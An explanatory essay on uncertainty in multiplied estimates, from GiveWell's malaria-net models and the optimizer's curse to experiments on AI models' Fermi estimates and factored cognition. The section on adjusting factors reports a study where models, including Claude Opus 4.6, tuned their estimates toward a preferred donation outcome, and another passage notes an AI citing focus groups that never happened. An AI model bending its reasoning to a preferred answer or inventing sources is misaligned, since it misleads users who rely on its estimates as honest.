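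GiveWell's own calculation for a later grant gives a similar result. In May 2026 it approved its largest grant ever, $276 million for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) puts the grant at 16x, with a 50% range of 5.4x to 20.8x. A lognormal distribution with that range has a median of 10.6x and a mean of 17.5x, so 16x seems closer to a mean than a median. Under the same assumption, the true value has about a 28% chance of being below 6x, GiveWell's minimum for funding a program. GiveWell accepts this risk, which is reasonable for a funder that cares about the mean.

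### Correlated inputs and missing factors

If the errors in the five factors have a correlation of 0.3, the 90% range widens from a factor of 13 to a factor of 44. Correlation also changes the mean of the product. For example, two factors that are each equally likely to be 1 or 3 both average 2. If they are independent, their product averages 4. If they are always high or low together, it averages (1 + 9) ÷ 2 = 5. If one is high whenever the other is low, it is always 3. In the five-factor model with a correlation of 0.3, the true mean is about four times the product of the factors' means.

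A negative correlation between two factors would make the product of their averages too high. GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* reports that malaria kills an unusually large share of children there and that nets wear out quickly. If nets also wore out fastest in the provinces where malaria is worst, multiplying the national death rate by the average life of a net would overstate the benefit. A separate calculation for each province would avoid the error.

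An error in an input that several models share affects some comparisons and not others. GiveWell used to express every score as a multiple of the cash transfers made by the charity GiveDirectly. It then concluded from new research that this program was three to four times as cost-effective as it had thought (GiveWell, 2026). This didn't change how nets ranked against vaccines, because both scores had the same denominator. But nets that had seemed 15 times as good as GiveDirectly's program would now be only about four or five times as good. GiveWell has since replaced the benchmark with a fixed definition close to the old value, so its scores still look the same.

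A model's ranges will not reveal a factor that it leaves out, such as the correction for double counting in the car accident example. GiveWell's reviews of past grants, described in its *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026), provide some evidence of how much this matters. GiveWell had expected about half the people near its chlorine dispensers in Africa to use them to treat their water, but the actual share was about a third of that. The charity's routine monitoring had suggested much higher use, and the model had in effect no factor for whether that monitoring was reliable. GiveWell's Julie Faller attributed the gap to three or four biases that multiplied together. Four biases that each inflated an estimate by 32% would roughly triple it.

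Another review found an error in the opposite direction. GiveWell had predicted that a $17 million grant to New Incentives, which pays caregivers in northern Nigeria to have children vaccinated, would avert about 4,000 deaths. It now estimates about 8,000, mainly because the cost per child was half what it had expected. Both figures are model estimates. GiveWell updated the model's inputs but has not run a new trial, so any error in the estimated effect of vaccination on mortality could affect both.

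Errors of two- and threefold are roughly what we would expect from the ranges for nets. Alex Cohen, a program director at GiveWell, called the estimates "pretty noisy" and recalled that the New Incentives grant had hovered around the funding bar. GiveWell might have rejected it if it had treated 8x and 10x as clearly different. GiveWell learns much less about mistakes of that kind, because when it underestimates a program and turns it down, it has no grant to review.

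### Point estimates and the empty galaxy

Even a correct mean can give a badly wrong answer to a question that isn't about the mean. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, found this error in the debate about life on other planets. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked why, in a galaxy with so many stars, no one had seen signs of other civilizations. Researchers usually estimate the number of detectable civilizations with the Drake equation, a product of seven factors: the rate at which stars form, the share with planets, the number of habitable planets around each star that has planets, the shares on which life, intelligence and detectable technology develop, and the number of years a civilization stays detectable. Many published estimates are large, which makes the lack of signs seem paradoxical.

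Sandberg and colleagues explain the problem with an invented example. The chance that a star has a civilization is the product of nine factors, each of which could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2 with equal likelihood. Using the middle value of 0.1 for all nine gives one in a billion. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars that means 100 civilizations on average, and the chance of finding none at all is

e⁻¹⁰⁰ = 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

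They then repeatedly drew the nine factors at random from their ranges, and the galaxy was empty in 21.45% of the draws. The average number of civilizations is 100 under both methods because the factors are independent. But that average comes largely from a minority of draws with very many civilizations, and the median is about 9. The point estimates led to a wrong conclusion because they didn't account for cases in which several factors were small at once.

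The researchers did something similar with the real factors, repeatedly picking a published estimate for each one at random and multiplying the estimates. The resulting distribution had a mean of 53 million civilizations, a median of 100, and a 30% chance of fewer than one. Quoting only the mean would leave out the sizable chance of an empty galaxy.

This procedure may overstate the uncertainty. The researchers note that scientists disagree about which requirements belong under "habitable" and which under "life develops". A scientist who defines "habitable" strictly will count fewer planets but should give life a better chance on each, so that scientist's two estimates offset each other. Combining different scientists' estimates at random can pair one scientist's strict definition with another's low chance of life, which counts the same obstacle twice. However, the researchers also estimated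 the uncertainty from the science itself, and argued that for the origin of life it spans far more orders of magnitude than the published estimates do.

A funder considering a malaria grant often needs the mean, since saving ten lives is worth ten times as much as saving one. But whether intelligent life exists elsewhere, or whether a program will fall below the funding bar, is a question that depends on the whole distribution.

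### The optimizer's curse

Errors also matter when someone compares many estimates and picks the highest. Even if every estimate is right on average, the highest one is probably high partly because its error was upward, so its true value is probably lower than estimated. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect and showed that the expected shortfall can be substantial.

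In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, quoted in an online entry called *Optimizer's curse*, three options are each worth exactly zero, and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, all of it error. The overestimate is smaller when the options' true values differ, because the option with the highest estimate is then often the best one. Smith and Winkler (2007) calculated that if the true values are 1 apart, the chosen option is the best one 73% of the time and its value is overestimated by 0.54 on average. If they are 3 apart, the figures are 98% and 0.07. These results correct a simulation error in the original article, which had put the overestimate at only 0.22 for options 1 apart.

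More noise makes the curse worse. Imagine that a charity evaluator models ten programs, each of which is truly 10x, and that the errors are independent. The highest of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 spreads above the middle, so the typical score of the winner is

error of 0.1 OOM: 10 × 10^(1.54 × 0.1) = 14x;

error of 0.3 OOM: 10 × 10^(1.54 × 0.3) = 29x;

error of 0.67 OOM: 10 × 10^(1.54 × 0.67) = 108x.

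The last error is the one from the five-factor model above. An evaluator who used such models to choose the best of ten identical programs would typically expect more than ten times the benefit it got. If some programs are harder to model than others, the one chosen will tend to be one of the harder ones. Funding every program above a bar, as GiveWell does, creates a milder form of the same bias, because overestimated programs are more likely to clear the bar.

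### Simulation, shrinkage and outside checks

Monte Carlo simulation, the method used for the nine-factor galaxy, replaces each input with a distribution. A computer draws one value from each distribution, runs the model with those values, and repeats this thousands of times. The results give the mean, the median and the chance of missing a target. The method also works for models that mix products and sums, as GiveWell's does. But people have to supply the distributions and specify how the inputs vary together. If they are overconfident or treat correlated inputs as independent, the simulated range will be too narrow. Simulation also doesn't correct the optimizer's curse, since a program whose inputs are too optimistic will have a simulated mean that is too high.

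Sensitivity analysis is simpler. The analyst changes one input at a time and records the result, as in GiveWell's table. This shows where more research would help most, but not what happens when several inputs are wrong together. GiveWell concentrated its research for the DRC grant on how many children malaria kills, how long nets last and how well they work. The first two are the largest sources of uncertainty in the Nigerian model as well.

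The remedy for the optimizer's curse is shrinkage, which pulls each estimate toward a prior, meaning what one would expect of a program of that type before modeling it. The noisier the estimate, the further it moves. Smith and Winkler call this kind of Bayesian adjustment "disciplined skepticism". On a log scale, the estimate gets the weight

w = prior variance ÷ (prior variance + error variance),

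and the prior gets the rest. Suppose that programs of a certain type have a median score of 5x, with a spread of 0.3 OOM. A well-studied program scores 20x with an error of 0.3 OOM, and a speculative one scores 40x with an error of 0.6 OOM. Then

well-studied: w = 0.09 ÷ 0.18 = 0.5; adjusted median 5 × (20 ÷ 5)^0.5 = 10x;

speculative: w = 0.09 ÷ 0.45 = 0.2; adjusted median 5 × (40 ÷ 5)^0.2 = 7.6x.

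The well-studied program now ranks higher, with an adjusted mean of 11x compared with 9x for the other. If all estimates were equally noisy and had the same prior, shrinkage would lower the high scores without changing their order.

But the answer depends on the prior. If programs of this type vary by 0.6 OOM instead of 0.3, the adjusted means become 18x and 23x, and the speculative program is ahead again. Few evaluators know this variation to within a factor of two. One solution is hierarchical analysis, which estimates the average and the variation from the group of options. A post on a statistics blog, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), notes that Smith and Winkler's article and one the blogger published a year later both took this approach. It works best with many comparable options, and a funder choosing among four very different programs has little data for estimating the variation.

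Evaluators can also shrink the inputs. GiveWell pulls its estimates of malaria deaths in particular regions toward the national average, and in its 2023 report on nets it discounted the evidence on later income by 70%. The product needs no further adjustment if every input is a properly shrunk mean and the remaining errors are independent, but an evaluator can rarely be sure of either condition.

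Finally, an evaluator can compare the product with an estimate that does not rely on the same chain of factors, such as a direct judgment by someone who knows the program well. A direct judgment has its own error, so it is best treated as another estimate to weigh, and a large disagreement is a reason to recheck the inputs. The judgment is less useful if the person has already seen the model's answer. GiveWell, which calls its numbers "extremely rough", relies heavily on other considerations, such as a charity's track record, when two programs have similar scores.

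A direct measurement is better when one exists. For the DRC grant, GiveWell used a household survey to compare children born just before and just after earlier net campaigns. Its model predicted a 28% fall in malaria deaths in the first year. Up to half of child deaths in the areas studied may involve malaria, so deaths from all causes should have fallen by at most about 14%. GiveWell's *Footnotes for "Our Largest Grant To Date"* gives the measured fall as 16%. That is close to the prediction, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of about 34% to a rise of about 4%, so the first-year result is also compatible with no effect or with one more than twice as large as predicted. The evidence was stronger when GiveWell considered all the children born after a campaign together. The comparison tests only the predicted effect on deaths, not the model's assumptions about costs or about whether other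 funders would have paid for the nets.

### Models drafted or checked by AI

AI can now write a cost-effectiveness model in minutes. In January 2025 the research group QURI released Squiggle AI, which drafts models in Squiggle, a programming language for calculating with probability distributions. It ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic has since replaced several times. The AI writes a first version, corrects it until the code runs, and then revises the estimates and documents them if the user asks. *Introducing Squiggle AI* reports that most runs took 20 seconds to three minutes, and that the tool's main user needed 10 to 30 minutes per model instead of two to three hours.

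These figures measure only speed. The developers had no quantitative measure of the models' quality, partly because cost-effectiveness estimates are hard to check against the truth. From experience, they warn that the AI is often highly overconfident, leaves out important considerations and can reach very different results on different runs. They recommend generating two to four models for each question. Comparing runs shows some of the random variation, but it will not reveal a factor that the AI leaves out every time.

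In one published example, Squiggle AI compared two uses of $1 billion. It estimated that funding the Against Malaria Foundation would produce 8 million years of healthy life and restoring Notre-Dame cathedral would produce 9,000. The malaria estimate can be roughly checked against GiveWell's cost of $5,875 per young child's death averted in Nigeria. At that cost, $1 billion would avert about 170,000 deaths. If each of those children gained 50 healthy years, the total would be 8.5 million, which is close to Squiggle AI's estimate. But GiveWell's estimates have been public for years, so the AI's estimate may simply reflect them through its training data. There is no comparable figure for the cathedral.

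In another example, a reader asked about a European Union rule that keeps caps attached to plastic bottles. In two runs that used background research, the AI estimated a cost of roughly €5.1 billion and a gain of 30 to 3,000 years of healthy life. It guessed the health gain directly instead of splitting it into parts, and the developer who ran the question thought the range was wildly overconfident if it was meant to include sea life. A model can therefore look like a detailed decomposition even when its most important number is a direct guess.

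Between May and September 2025, GiveWell gave AI models its research on six types of program and asked them to find weaknesses. The AI first generated 20 to 30 criticisms, then checked whether each was new and how much it might change the result, and kept the best 15. According to GiveWell's *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025), staff found about 15% of the criticisms useful. By December, their informal impression was that about 30% of newer models' criticisms were useful. Preparing the material and reviewing the output took about 75 minutes per topic.

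In GiveWell's case, AI was more helpful in choosing a model's components than in estimating them. Its useful criticisms were often about missing factors. GiveWell had estimated the benefit of treating malnourished children from their weight before and after treatment. The AI pointed out that programs admit children when their weight is at its lowest, so some would have recovered anyway, and GiveWell agreed that this probably inflated its estimate. The AI was much worse with numbers. It would suggest, without a solid basis, that a problem could lower cost-effectiveness by 15–25%, and it cited focus groups in Kenya and Malawi that never took place.

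The trial measured whether staff found the criticisms worth pursuing, not whether the models became more accurate. GiveWell also did not rigorously compare the AI with researchers spending the same 75 minutes on their own. One critic, in *GiveWell’s AI red-teaming limitations aren’t a model problem*, blamed the single long prompt and built a six-stage system instead. Phillips, who worked on the trial at GiveWell, replied that GiveWell had since built its own system of several AI agents and that the new system performed better, but gave no figures.

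The size of the models was another obstacle. Phillips described attempts to have an AI convert GiveWell's most complex spreadsheets, with more than 1,500 lines and ten tabs, into databases, but the AI took shortcuts or ran out of room. *What We Learned From Red Teaming Our Top Charities*, an earlier review by GiveWell's staff, concluded that the models had become too complex and that their assumptions were sometimes inconsistent. For every death directly due to malaria, the models for nets and preventive drugs assumed 0.75 indirect deaths, while the model for water chlorination assumed more than 2 for its equivalent figure. Finding such inconsistencies is tedious for people and would be a good task for AI. In a podcast recorded in August 2026, GiveWell said that it had trained an AI model to catch errors in its cost-effectiveness models under human supervision. It has not published how many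 errors the AI finds or misses, and it said its attempts to use AI for criticism had been less successful.

Health economists have run more formal trials, mostly to see whether AI can build a working model. Patel and Cook, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Automated Health Economic Model Development*, evaluated an AI system on four representative models, two in Excel and two in the programming language R. Users supplied the clinical and economic inputs, so the AI did not have to judge any of the components. Amdahl and Grindley, in *Rapid and High-Fidelity Replication of Economic Models*, tested how well a commercial tool made by their employer could replicate models. Replication is a demanding test of programming, but an AI that reproduces a model perfectly also reproduces its mistakes. Henderson, Bilimoria and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Impact of Large Language Models*, studied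 how much time AI assistance saves in building a new model.

None of these trials was designed to test whether an AI-drafted model predicts a program's results better than a human-built model or a direct guess. A researcher could use GiveWell's reviews of past grants to test this. For example, they could give an AI only the evidence available in 2020, have it both model the New Incentives grant and estimate the result directly, and compare the two answers with what GiveWell now believes. The test would need an AI that had not already learned the outcome. It would also need dozens of grants, because twofold or threefold errors are normal for these models and the better method could easily be less accurate on any one grant.

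## Experiments with AI models estimating quantities

Most tests of how well AI models estimate quantities use Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates, such as how many jelly beans fill a bucket. Few compare direct estimates with estimates built from components. In the largest test that makes this comparison, models were much less accurate when a program multiplied the components they had listed than when they estimated directly, although the test's format may explain part of the loss.

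### The realFP questions

Kalyan, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *How Much Coffee Was Consumed During EMNLP 2019?*, collected 928 Fermi problems from websites, quizzes and science olympiads and called the set realFP. For each question they wrote one possible solution, made up of facts and a short program that combines them. A bucket holds about 0.67 cubic feet and a jelly bean takes up about 0.00012, so the reference answer is 0.67 ÷ 0.00012 = 5,583 beans. They scored estimates by

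score = 1 − (error in orders of magnitude ÷ 3),

with a minimum of 0. An exact answer earns 1, an answer off by a factor of ten earns 0.67, and an answer off by a factor of 1,000 or more earns nothing.

The researchers trained T5, a Google language model, to answer either by stating a number directly or by writing a program with its own components, which a computer then ran. In two of the three conditions, they also gave it the facts from the reference solution.

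| Facts supplied | Direct answer | Decomposed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Only the relevant facts | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Relevant and irrelevant facts | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| None | 0.21 | 0.04 |

Decomposition improved T5's accuracy when it was given the right values and greatly reduced it when T5 had to supply its own. Supplying these facts gives decomposition a large advantage, because the facts show which components to use, and combining them correctly produces exactly the reference answer. Without the facts, about a quarter of the programs failed to run and scored zero, but counting only those that ran would raise the score to just 0.05. All these scores are poor; answering 1,000 to every question would have scored 0.22.

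On the jelly bean question, T5 chose the right components but estimated the bucket's volume at 0.005 cubic feet and the bean's at 0.0005. The first figure was 134 times too small and the second about 4 times too large. Because the program divided the bucket's volume by the bean's, its answer was too low by a factor of 558. For the number of cigarettes people have smoked throughout history, T5 multiplied 10 by 10 and answered 100, while the reference answer is about 10¹⁵. Its estimate of the number of people in the air over Europe was close, at 100,000 against 85,090, but only because it multiplied 10,000 people in the air by "10 stations in Europe".

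Later models did better without being given any facts. *LLM for Complex Reasoning Task* (Liu, Rabat Villarreal and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 on 556 of the questions, and the models scored between 0.40 and 0.50. A score of 0.50 means an average error of 1.5 orders of magnitude (OOM), or a factor of about 32, with errors above 3 OOM counted as 3. More detailed prompts raised the scores by only 0.02 to 0.03. The models wrote those prompts themselves, and the prompts differed in several ways, so the gain is weak evidence about the effect of decomposition.

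Clear wording mattered more. With the most detailed prompts, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50 on questions it had classified as clear and concise, and 0.35 on the rest. Part of the error on Fermi problems therefore probably comes from disagreement about what the question means, which affects both direct and decomposed estimates.

### Errors that repeat

Fortuna and Bertalanič measured how much it helps to ask a model the same question repeatedly and average its answers. They used 2.51 million answers that 15 models gave to 529 realFP questions. The models had between 3 billion and 72 billion parameters and were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. Each model typically answered every question about 350 times.

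The researchers split the error of each answer into an item-level error, which the model makes every time, and a random error, which varies between attempts. Suppose the true answer is 1,000 and a model answers 80,000, 100,000 and 125,000. The errors are 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 orders of magnitude (OOM). The item-level error is their average, 2.0, and the random errors are −0.1, 0 and +0.1. Averaging the three answers on the log scale cancels the random errors but leaves the item-level error, so the result is 100,000, which is still 100 times too high.

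For the median model, the item-level part accounted for 90.6% of the variance in errors across the questions. The formula for the variance of an average then gives, for thirty answers,

(1 + 29 × 0.906) ÷ 30 = 0.91,

so the average of thirty answers has 91% of the error variance of a single one. In terms of variance, thirty answers are worth 1.1 independent ones. The average size of the error, with any miss above 5 OOM counted as 5, fell by a median of 1.7% and by at most 5.4%. If the models had been right on average on each question, it would have fallen by 74–79%.

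A model's repeated answers to a question were independent in the sense that their deviations from its usual answer were essentially uncorrelated, but they scattered around the wrong number. Letting copies of a model read one another's answers and revise their own did not help much either. After two rounds, the typical disagreement within teams of five had shrunk by 93%, but the item-level error was almost unchanged.

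Different models also tend to make similar errors. After the researchers removed a general tendency to misjudge large and small numbers, two models' errors on individual items still had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.69. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with teams of copies of each model. But none of the 4,928 mixtures was significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model, gpt-oss-20b.

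The models' shared errors could come from similar training data, ambiguous questions or mistakes in the answer key. Fortuna and Bertalanič found 29 questions on which the models agreed with one another but not with the key, and the models were right in the four cases that could be checked. Removing all 29 questions changed the models' shared error by only about 5%, so mistakes in the key are not the main cause.

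Averaging works better when a model's answers vary widely. In *Probing LLM World Models*, Chuang, Narendran and colleagues (2025) asked ten models how many marbles, M&M's or quarters fit into containers such as a shot glass. They sampled 30 answers to each of 15 questions and took the median. The table compares the median's error with the error of a single answer generated by always choosing the most likely next word. An error of 1 means that the estimate was off by as much as the true value.

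| Model | Single answer | Median of 30 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70B) | 29.16 | 0.49 |
| GPT-3.5 | 16.82 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4 | 1.04 | 1.00 |

The median of people's guesses had an error of 0.57. Llama 2 sometimes gave answers so large that the mean of its 30 answers had an error of over 4,500. Outliers like these have little effect on a median. GPT-4 rarely produced them, and its median was barely better than its single answer.

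These results also apply to the components of a decomposed estimate. If a model misjudges how often people order pizza by about the same factor every time, asking it thirty times will hardly improve its estimate of that component or the final estimate.

### The pull toward a million

The item-level errors had a pattern that looks favorable to decomposition. All 15 models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, with the typical changeover at about 2 million. Below a million every model's estimates were too high on average, and above a billion every model's were too low. For one of the largest models, Qwen2.5-72B, the fitted error was

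error = −0.37 × (log₁₀ of the true answer − 5.6).

The error is −1.6 orders of magnitude (about 40 times too low) when the true answer is 10 billion, and +1.3 orders of magnitude (about 20 times too high) when it is 100. People who guessed very large numbers directly were also too low on average, and decomposition helped them most on those questions.

But the pull explained only 17% of the variance in the median model's item-level errors, and most of the error came from misjudging particular items. Removing the pull completely and changing nothing else would reduce the typical item-level error by about 9% (√0.83 = 0.91).

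The pattern is also harder to use than it seems, because a user sees the estimate and not the true answer. When Fortuna and Bertalanič fitted a line that predicted the true answer from the models' estimates, its slope was less than one. If the slope were 0.8 and the center a million, an estimate of 10 billion would be 4 orders of magnitude above the center, but the true answer would typically be only 3.2 orders of magnitude above it, or about 1.6 billion. Although models tend to underestimate large quantities, their large estimates tend to be too high, because many of them are large by mistake. The optimizer's curse has the same cause. Users therefore can't assume that the true answer is even larger than a model's huge estimate.

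Decomposition could also produce estimates that are too high if a model overestimates a small rate and then multiplies it by a large population, as happened when people estimated Argentine immigration.

The pull may be weaker in better models. The two most accurate models showed almost none of it on a second set of questions, from the Science Olympiad, where their slopes were −0.06 and 0.00. But their slopes on realFP were clearly negative, at −0.25 and −0.22.

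### What the baseline prompt asked for

Fortuna and Bertalanič also compared several ways of prompting the models to break questions down. Interpreting the results requires knowing what the models did in the baseline condition.

The baseline prompt already tells the model to break the quantity into a short chain of factors, give each a round value with its unit, and combine them. But it also requires the reply to give the "answer and confidence FIRST, then reasoning". With thinking modes off, the model wrote its number before listing any factors, so the factors could only justify that number. The baseline is therefore closer to a direct judgment than its instructions suggest.

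An earlier version of the prompt also put the answer first but asked only for brief step-by-step reasoning, while the newer version asks for factors. Across the six models tested with both, the average error fell from 2.53 orders of magnitude with the earlier prompt to 2.34 with the newer one. The two models that improved most, by 0.37 and 0.39 orders of magnitude, were among the least accurate. The three most accurate models each improved by less than 0.1, too little to distinguish from zero.

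This is the study's closest comparison between a plain request and a request to decompose. But if the models gave their estimate before writing out the factors, multiplying those factors can't explain the gain. The newer prompt also warns about dropping a factor of ten and tells the model to aim for the right order of magnitude. The models' average overestimate shrank from 0.88 to 0.55 orders of magnitude, so the new wording may simply have led them to give lower numbers.

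### Templates and computed products

In one test, the researchers gave each of the five different models in a team a different method template, instead of giving them all the same baseline prompt. In another, the models listed their factors and a program multiplied them. The table shows how the average team error changed, with 95% confidence intervals, and how many individual answers were off by more than a factor of 100.

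| Condition | Compared with | Change in team error (OOM) | Answers off by more than 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline prompt | – | – | 51.5% |
| Five templates | Baseline | −0.104 (−0.196 to −0.015) | 49.4% |
| Computed product | Baseline | +0.540 (+0.363 to +0.720) | 66.9% |
| Computed product with a list of constants | Computed product | +0.279 (+0.082 to +0.478) | 70.8% |

The templates reduced the error by about 4.6%. This reduction was significant on its own (p = 0.022), but not after correction for the six comparisons the researchers had planned (p = 0.089). When they combined the team's answers using the median instead of the geometric mean, the corrected p-value rose to 0.306.

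Even a firm result would be weak evidence for decomposition, because only two of the five templates involve components. One starts from the units the answer must have, and the other has the model label each quantity as known, bounded or too uncertain to use. Of the other three, one is the baseline prompt, one has the model compare the quantity with a similar one it knows but not list factors, and one takes the middle of a lower and an upper bound. The test therefore compares a mixture of methods with a single one, and any gain may come from the variety.

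Using the computed product made estimates much worse, and this result held after the correction. The researchers had expected arithmetic slips to cause much of the error, but a calculator only helps if the factors are right. Fortuna and Bertalanič conclude that the models chose bad factors, and that the product of several wrong factors can be further off than a single wrong intuitive estimate.

The spread of the answers supports this explanation. Answers to the same question typically had a spread of 2.0 orders of magnitude (OOM) in the baseline condition and 3.3 OOM with computed products. Four independent factors would produce a spread of 3.3 OOM if each had a spread of about 1.6 OOM, or a factor of 40. To match the baseline, each would need a spread of no more than 1 OOM, and less if their errors were positively correlated. The correlation between different team members' errors fell from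 0.79 to 0.15, which would normally help a team, but the individual answers had become so much worse that the teams still did worse.

The program also didn't check whether the product was plausible. A person who multiplied 10 by 10 and got 100 cigarettes for all of history would notice that something was wrong. In the baseline condition, a model gave a single overall number, which it could keep within a plausible range.

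The format probably made the estimates worse. The model had to write its factors as numbers joined by multiplication and division signs, without units or words, before explaining what each number stood for. It could easily put one length in kilometers and another in meters, or omit a conversion. The format also ruled out addition, so a model could not add up cars and trucks before multiplying. A fairer test would let the model name each factor and reason about its value before writing the number, and would compare the computed product with a final answer from a model that had seen that product.

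The list of constants was meant to supply reliable values, such as the world population and the density of water, but it made the computed products even less accurate. Most questions depend on more specific values. A model told to use constants "when applicable" may have used them in calculations where they were irrelevant, but the study did not test this.

### Adjusting the factors to fit the answer

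If the model could see the product, it could catch absurd results, but it could also change the factors until they gave a preferred answer. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, observed this in much stronger models than those of Fortuna and Bertalanič. They asked each model nine Fermi questions, such as how many spots there are on all living giraffes, and used its median answer as a threshold. They then asked again, adding that the user had a bet with a friend and would donate to a good cause if the estimate was above the threshold and to a bad cause if it was not, or the reverse.

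If the bet had no effect, a model's estimates would fall on the favorable side about half the time. Estimates from Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so about 90% of the time, and those from GPT-5.6 about 58%.

In one summary of its reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 lowered its estimate until it fell below 40 million, the threshold for the donation to go to the good cause. The model began with 450 spots on each of 120,000 giraffes, or 54 million. It then reduced the number of spots per giraffe to 400, which gives 48 million, a figure described in the summary as "my honest answer regardless of how the question is framed". It next tried 350, for about 41 million, and settled on 300, for 36 million.

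No one knows how many spots giraffes have, so the experiment can't measure how much accuracy the models lost. The bet is also artificial, but a model could adjust its factors in the same way to reach an answer that merely seems plausible to it. The product would then only repeat the model's direct judgment while looking like independent support for it, as happens when a person does this. A user could not detect the adjustment from the final list of factors, since 300 spots per giraffe looks as reasonable as 450.

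### Ranges that are too narrow

An estimate built from uncertain parts needs a range for each part as well as a best guess. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) tested the ranges given by small AI models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, on FermiEval, a benchmark of Science Olympiad questions whose answers are powers of ten. Ranges that should have contained the true answer 99% of the time did so about 65% of the time.

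Asking GPT-4o mini for a higher confidence level made little difference to how often its ranges contained the answer. Its 90% ranges contained it 63% of the time, its 95% ranges 59% and its 99% ranges 64%. The model evidently did not widen its ranges enough to match the higher confidence levels.

If the errors follow a bell curve, 90% ranges that contain the true answer 63% of the time are too narrow by a factor of about 1.8. As with people, splitting an estimate into parts improves its range only if the model is less overconfident about the parts than about the whole. To correct the ranges, Epstein and colleagues measured how far the true answers fell outside them on 500 other questions, then widened every range by a fixed amount. This worked well, but it requires many similar questions with known answers.

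Larger models have the same weakness, although the evidence is limited. In *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd*, Brenne and Meske (2026) asked three models for 90% ranges on five realFP questions, 30 times each. The ranges contained the reference answer 81% of the time for GPT-5, 69% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 58% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Stronger models and looked-up components

Fortuna and Bertalanič tested models with at most 72 billion parameters, most of them below 15 billion, with thinking modes off and replies limited to 1,024 tokens. They name extended reasoning as one possible remedy for item-level error but did not test it. A model that reasons at length can work through its factors before it gives a number, try a second breakdown and compare the results.

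The best available evidence suggests that newer models make much smaller errors than the open-weight models. In Brenne and Meske's experiment, all three models gave median answers within a factor of 2.4 of the reference on all five questions, which included the cost of rebuilding the New York subway and the amount of blood people donate each day. The typical answer from the open-weight models was off by a factor of 9 to about 760, depending on the model. But five questions are very few, and because realFP has been public since 2021, the newer models may have seen the answers.

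Averaging also helped some of these models more than others. On the median of the five questions, taking the mean of 30 answers reduced the percentage error by 44% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 22% for GPT-5, but only 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose errors were mostly the same each time. This fits the split into item-level and random error, because averaging helps more when a model's usual answer is close to the truth and the rest of its error is random.

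The experiment does not show whether decomposition contributed to the accuracy. Brenne and Meske told the models to reason internally as they liked and to output only numbers, so the output does not reveal which questions, if any, the models split into parts.

Fortuna and Bertalanič also do not test the other remedy, which is to look up a value for each factor in the particular question. T5 did far better when given the relevant facts, but the components had already been chosen for it. A model that searches for values must first select the factors, and accurate values for the wrong factors would not improve its estimate.

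Even a little data can improve the estimate of a component. In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) asked models for 178 averages unlikely to appear in their training data, such as the average weight of US adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. They compared the answers of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with estimates from a few randomly chosen records.

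| Subject | o4-mini closer than 5 records | o4-mini closer than 30 records |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs and salaries | 37% | 9% |
| Company finance | 51% | 51% |
| Health | 74% | 38% |

For salaries, five records usually gave a better estimate than the model, and thirty almost always did. For company finance, the number of records made no difference, perhaps because a few very large deals dominate the averages and a small sample easily misses them. Combining the model's estimate with the records was usually more accurate than using the records alone. For the most uncertain component of an estimate, even a small sample of real data may therefore help more than many further answers from the model.

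## Experiments in which AI models answer a question through separate subquestions

Many questions have parts that are facts or judgments rather than numbers a program can multiply. A model can still answer these parts one at a time, in separate calls without shared reasoning. Ought, a nonprofit research group, developed this idea under the name factored cognition. Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes a thought experiment in which a person has 15 minutes to answer a question with the help of 100 equally capable assistants, who also have 15 minutes each. If every assistant could delegate to 100 more, the group might answer questions that none of its members could answer alone.

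Splitting a question into subquestions might make the answer more accurate. It might also make the answer easier to check, because a person can inspect each small step. The experiments suggest that a method often does only one of these.

### One question, several calls

*Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its method with the question of which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital. An AI model drafts the subquestions and the researchers check them. The first call to a model contains only a request to list the founding members. A program then inserts each answer into the next subquestion. The second subquestion asks for the members' capitals, and the third asks which of Brussels, Paris, Berlin, Rome, Luxembourg and Amsterdam lies furthest north. Only the final call contains the original question, along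 with the subquestions and their answers, and it returns "Germany".

If the first call had instead listed the 12 countries that signed the treaty creating the European Union in 1992, Copenhagen would have been the northernmost capital among them, and nothing in the later calls would have revealed the mistake. A model with a 90% chance of getting each of three subquestions right has only a 73% chance of getting all three right, so here too the parts must be much easier than the whole for splitting the question to improve accuracy.

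Answering a question in steps sometimes makes AI models more accurate. In an early test of GPT-3 by the research group EleutherAI, the model solved 66% of simple arithmetic problems when it worked step by step and 15% when it answered directly. On problems with three levels of nested brackets, the figures were 17% and 2%. The relative gain was larger on these harder problems, but the model still got most of them wrong.

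### Ought's trials with people

Ought first tested the idea on people. In 2018, 103 volunteer programmers worked on math problems in relay. Each had ten minutes with the notes and code before passing them to someone new. According to *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, they solved four of the 40 problems they started, in 48 hours of work, though many problems got only a few turns. Ought estimated that one participant working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem, but did not test this estimate rigorously.

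One chain of 41 people failed to fix a bug that was confined to a single line of code, probably because ten minutes was too short for anyone to understand the whole program. A participant recalled making the most progress when earlier participants had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

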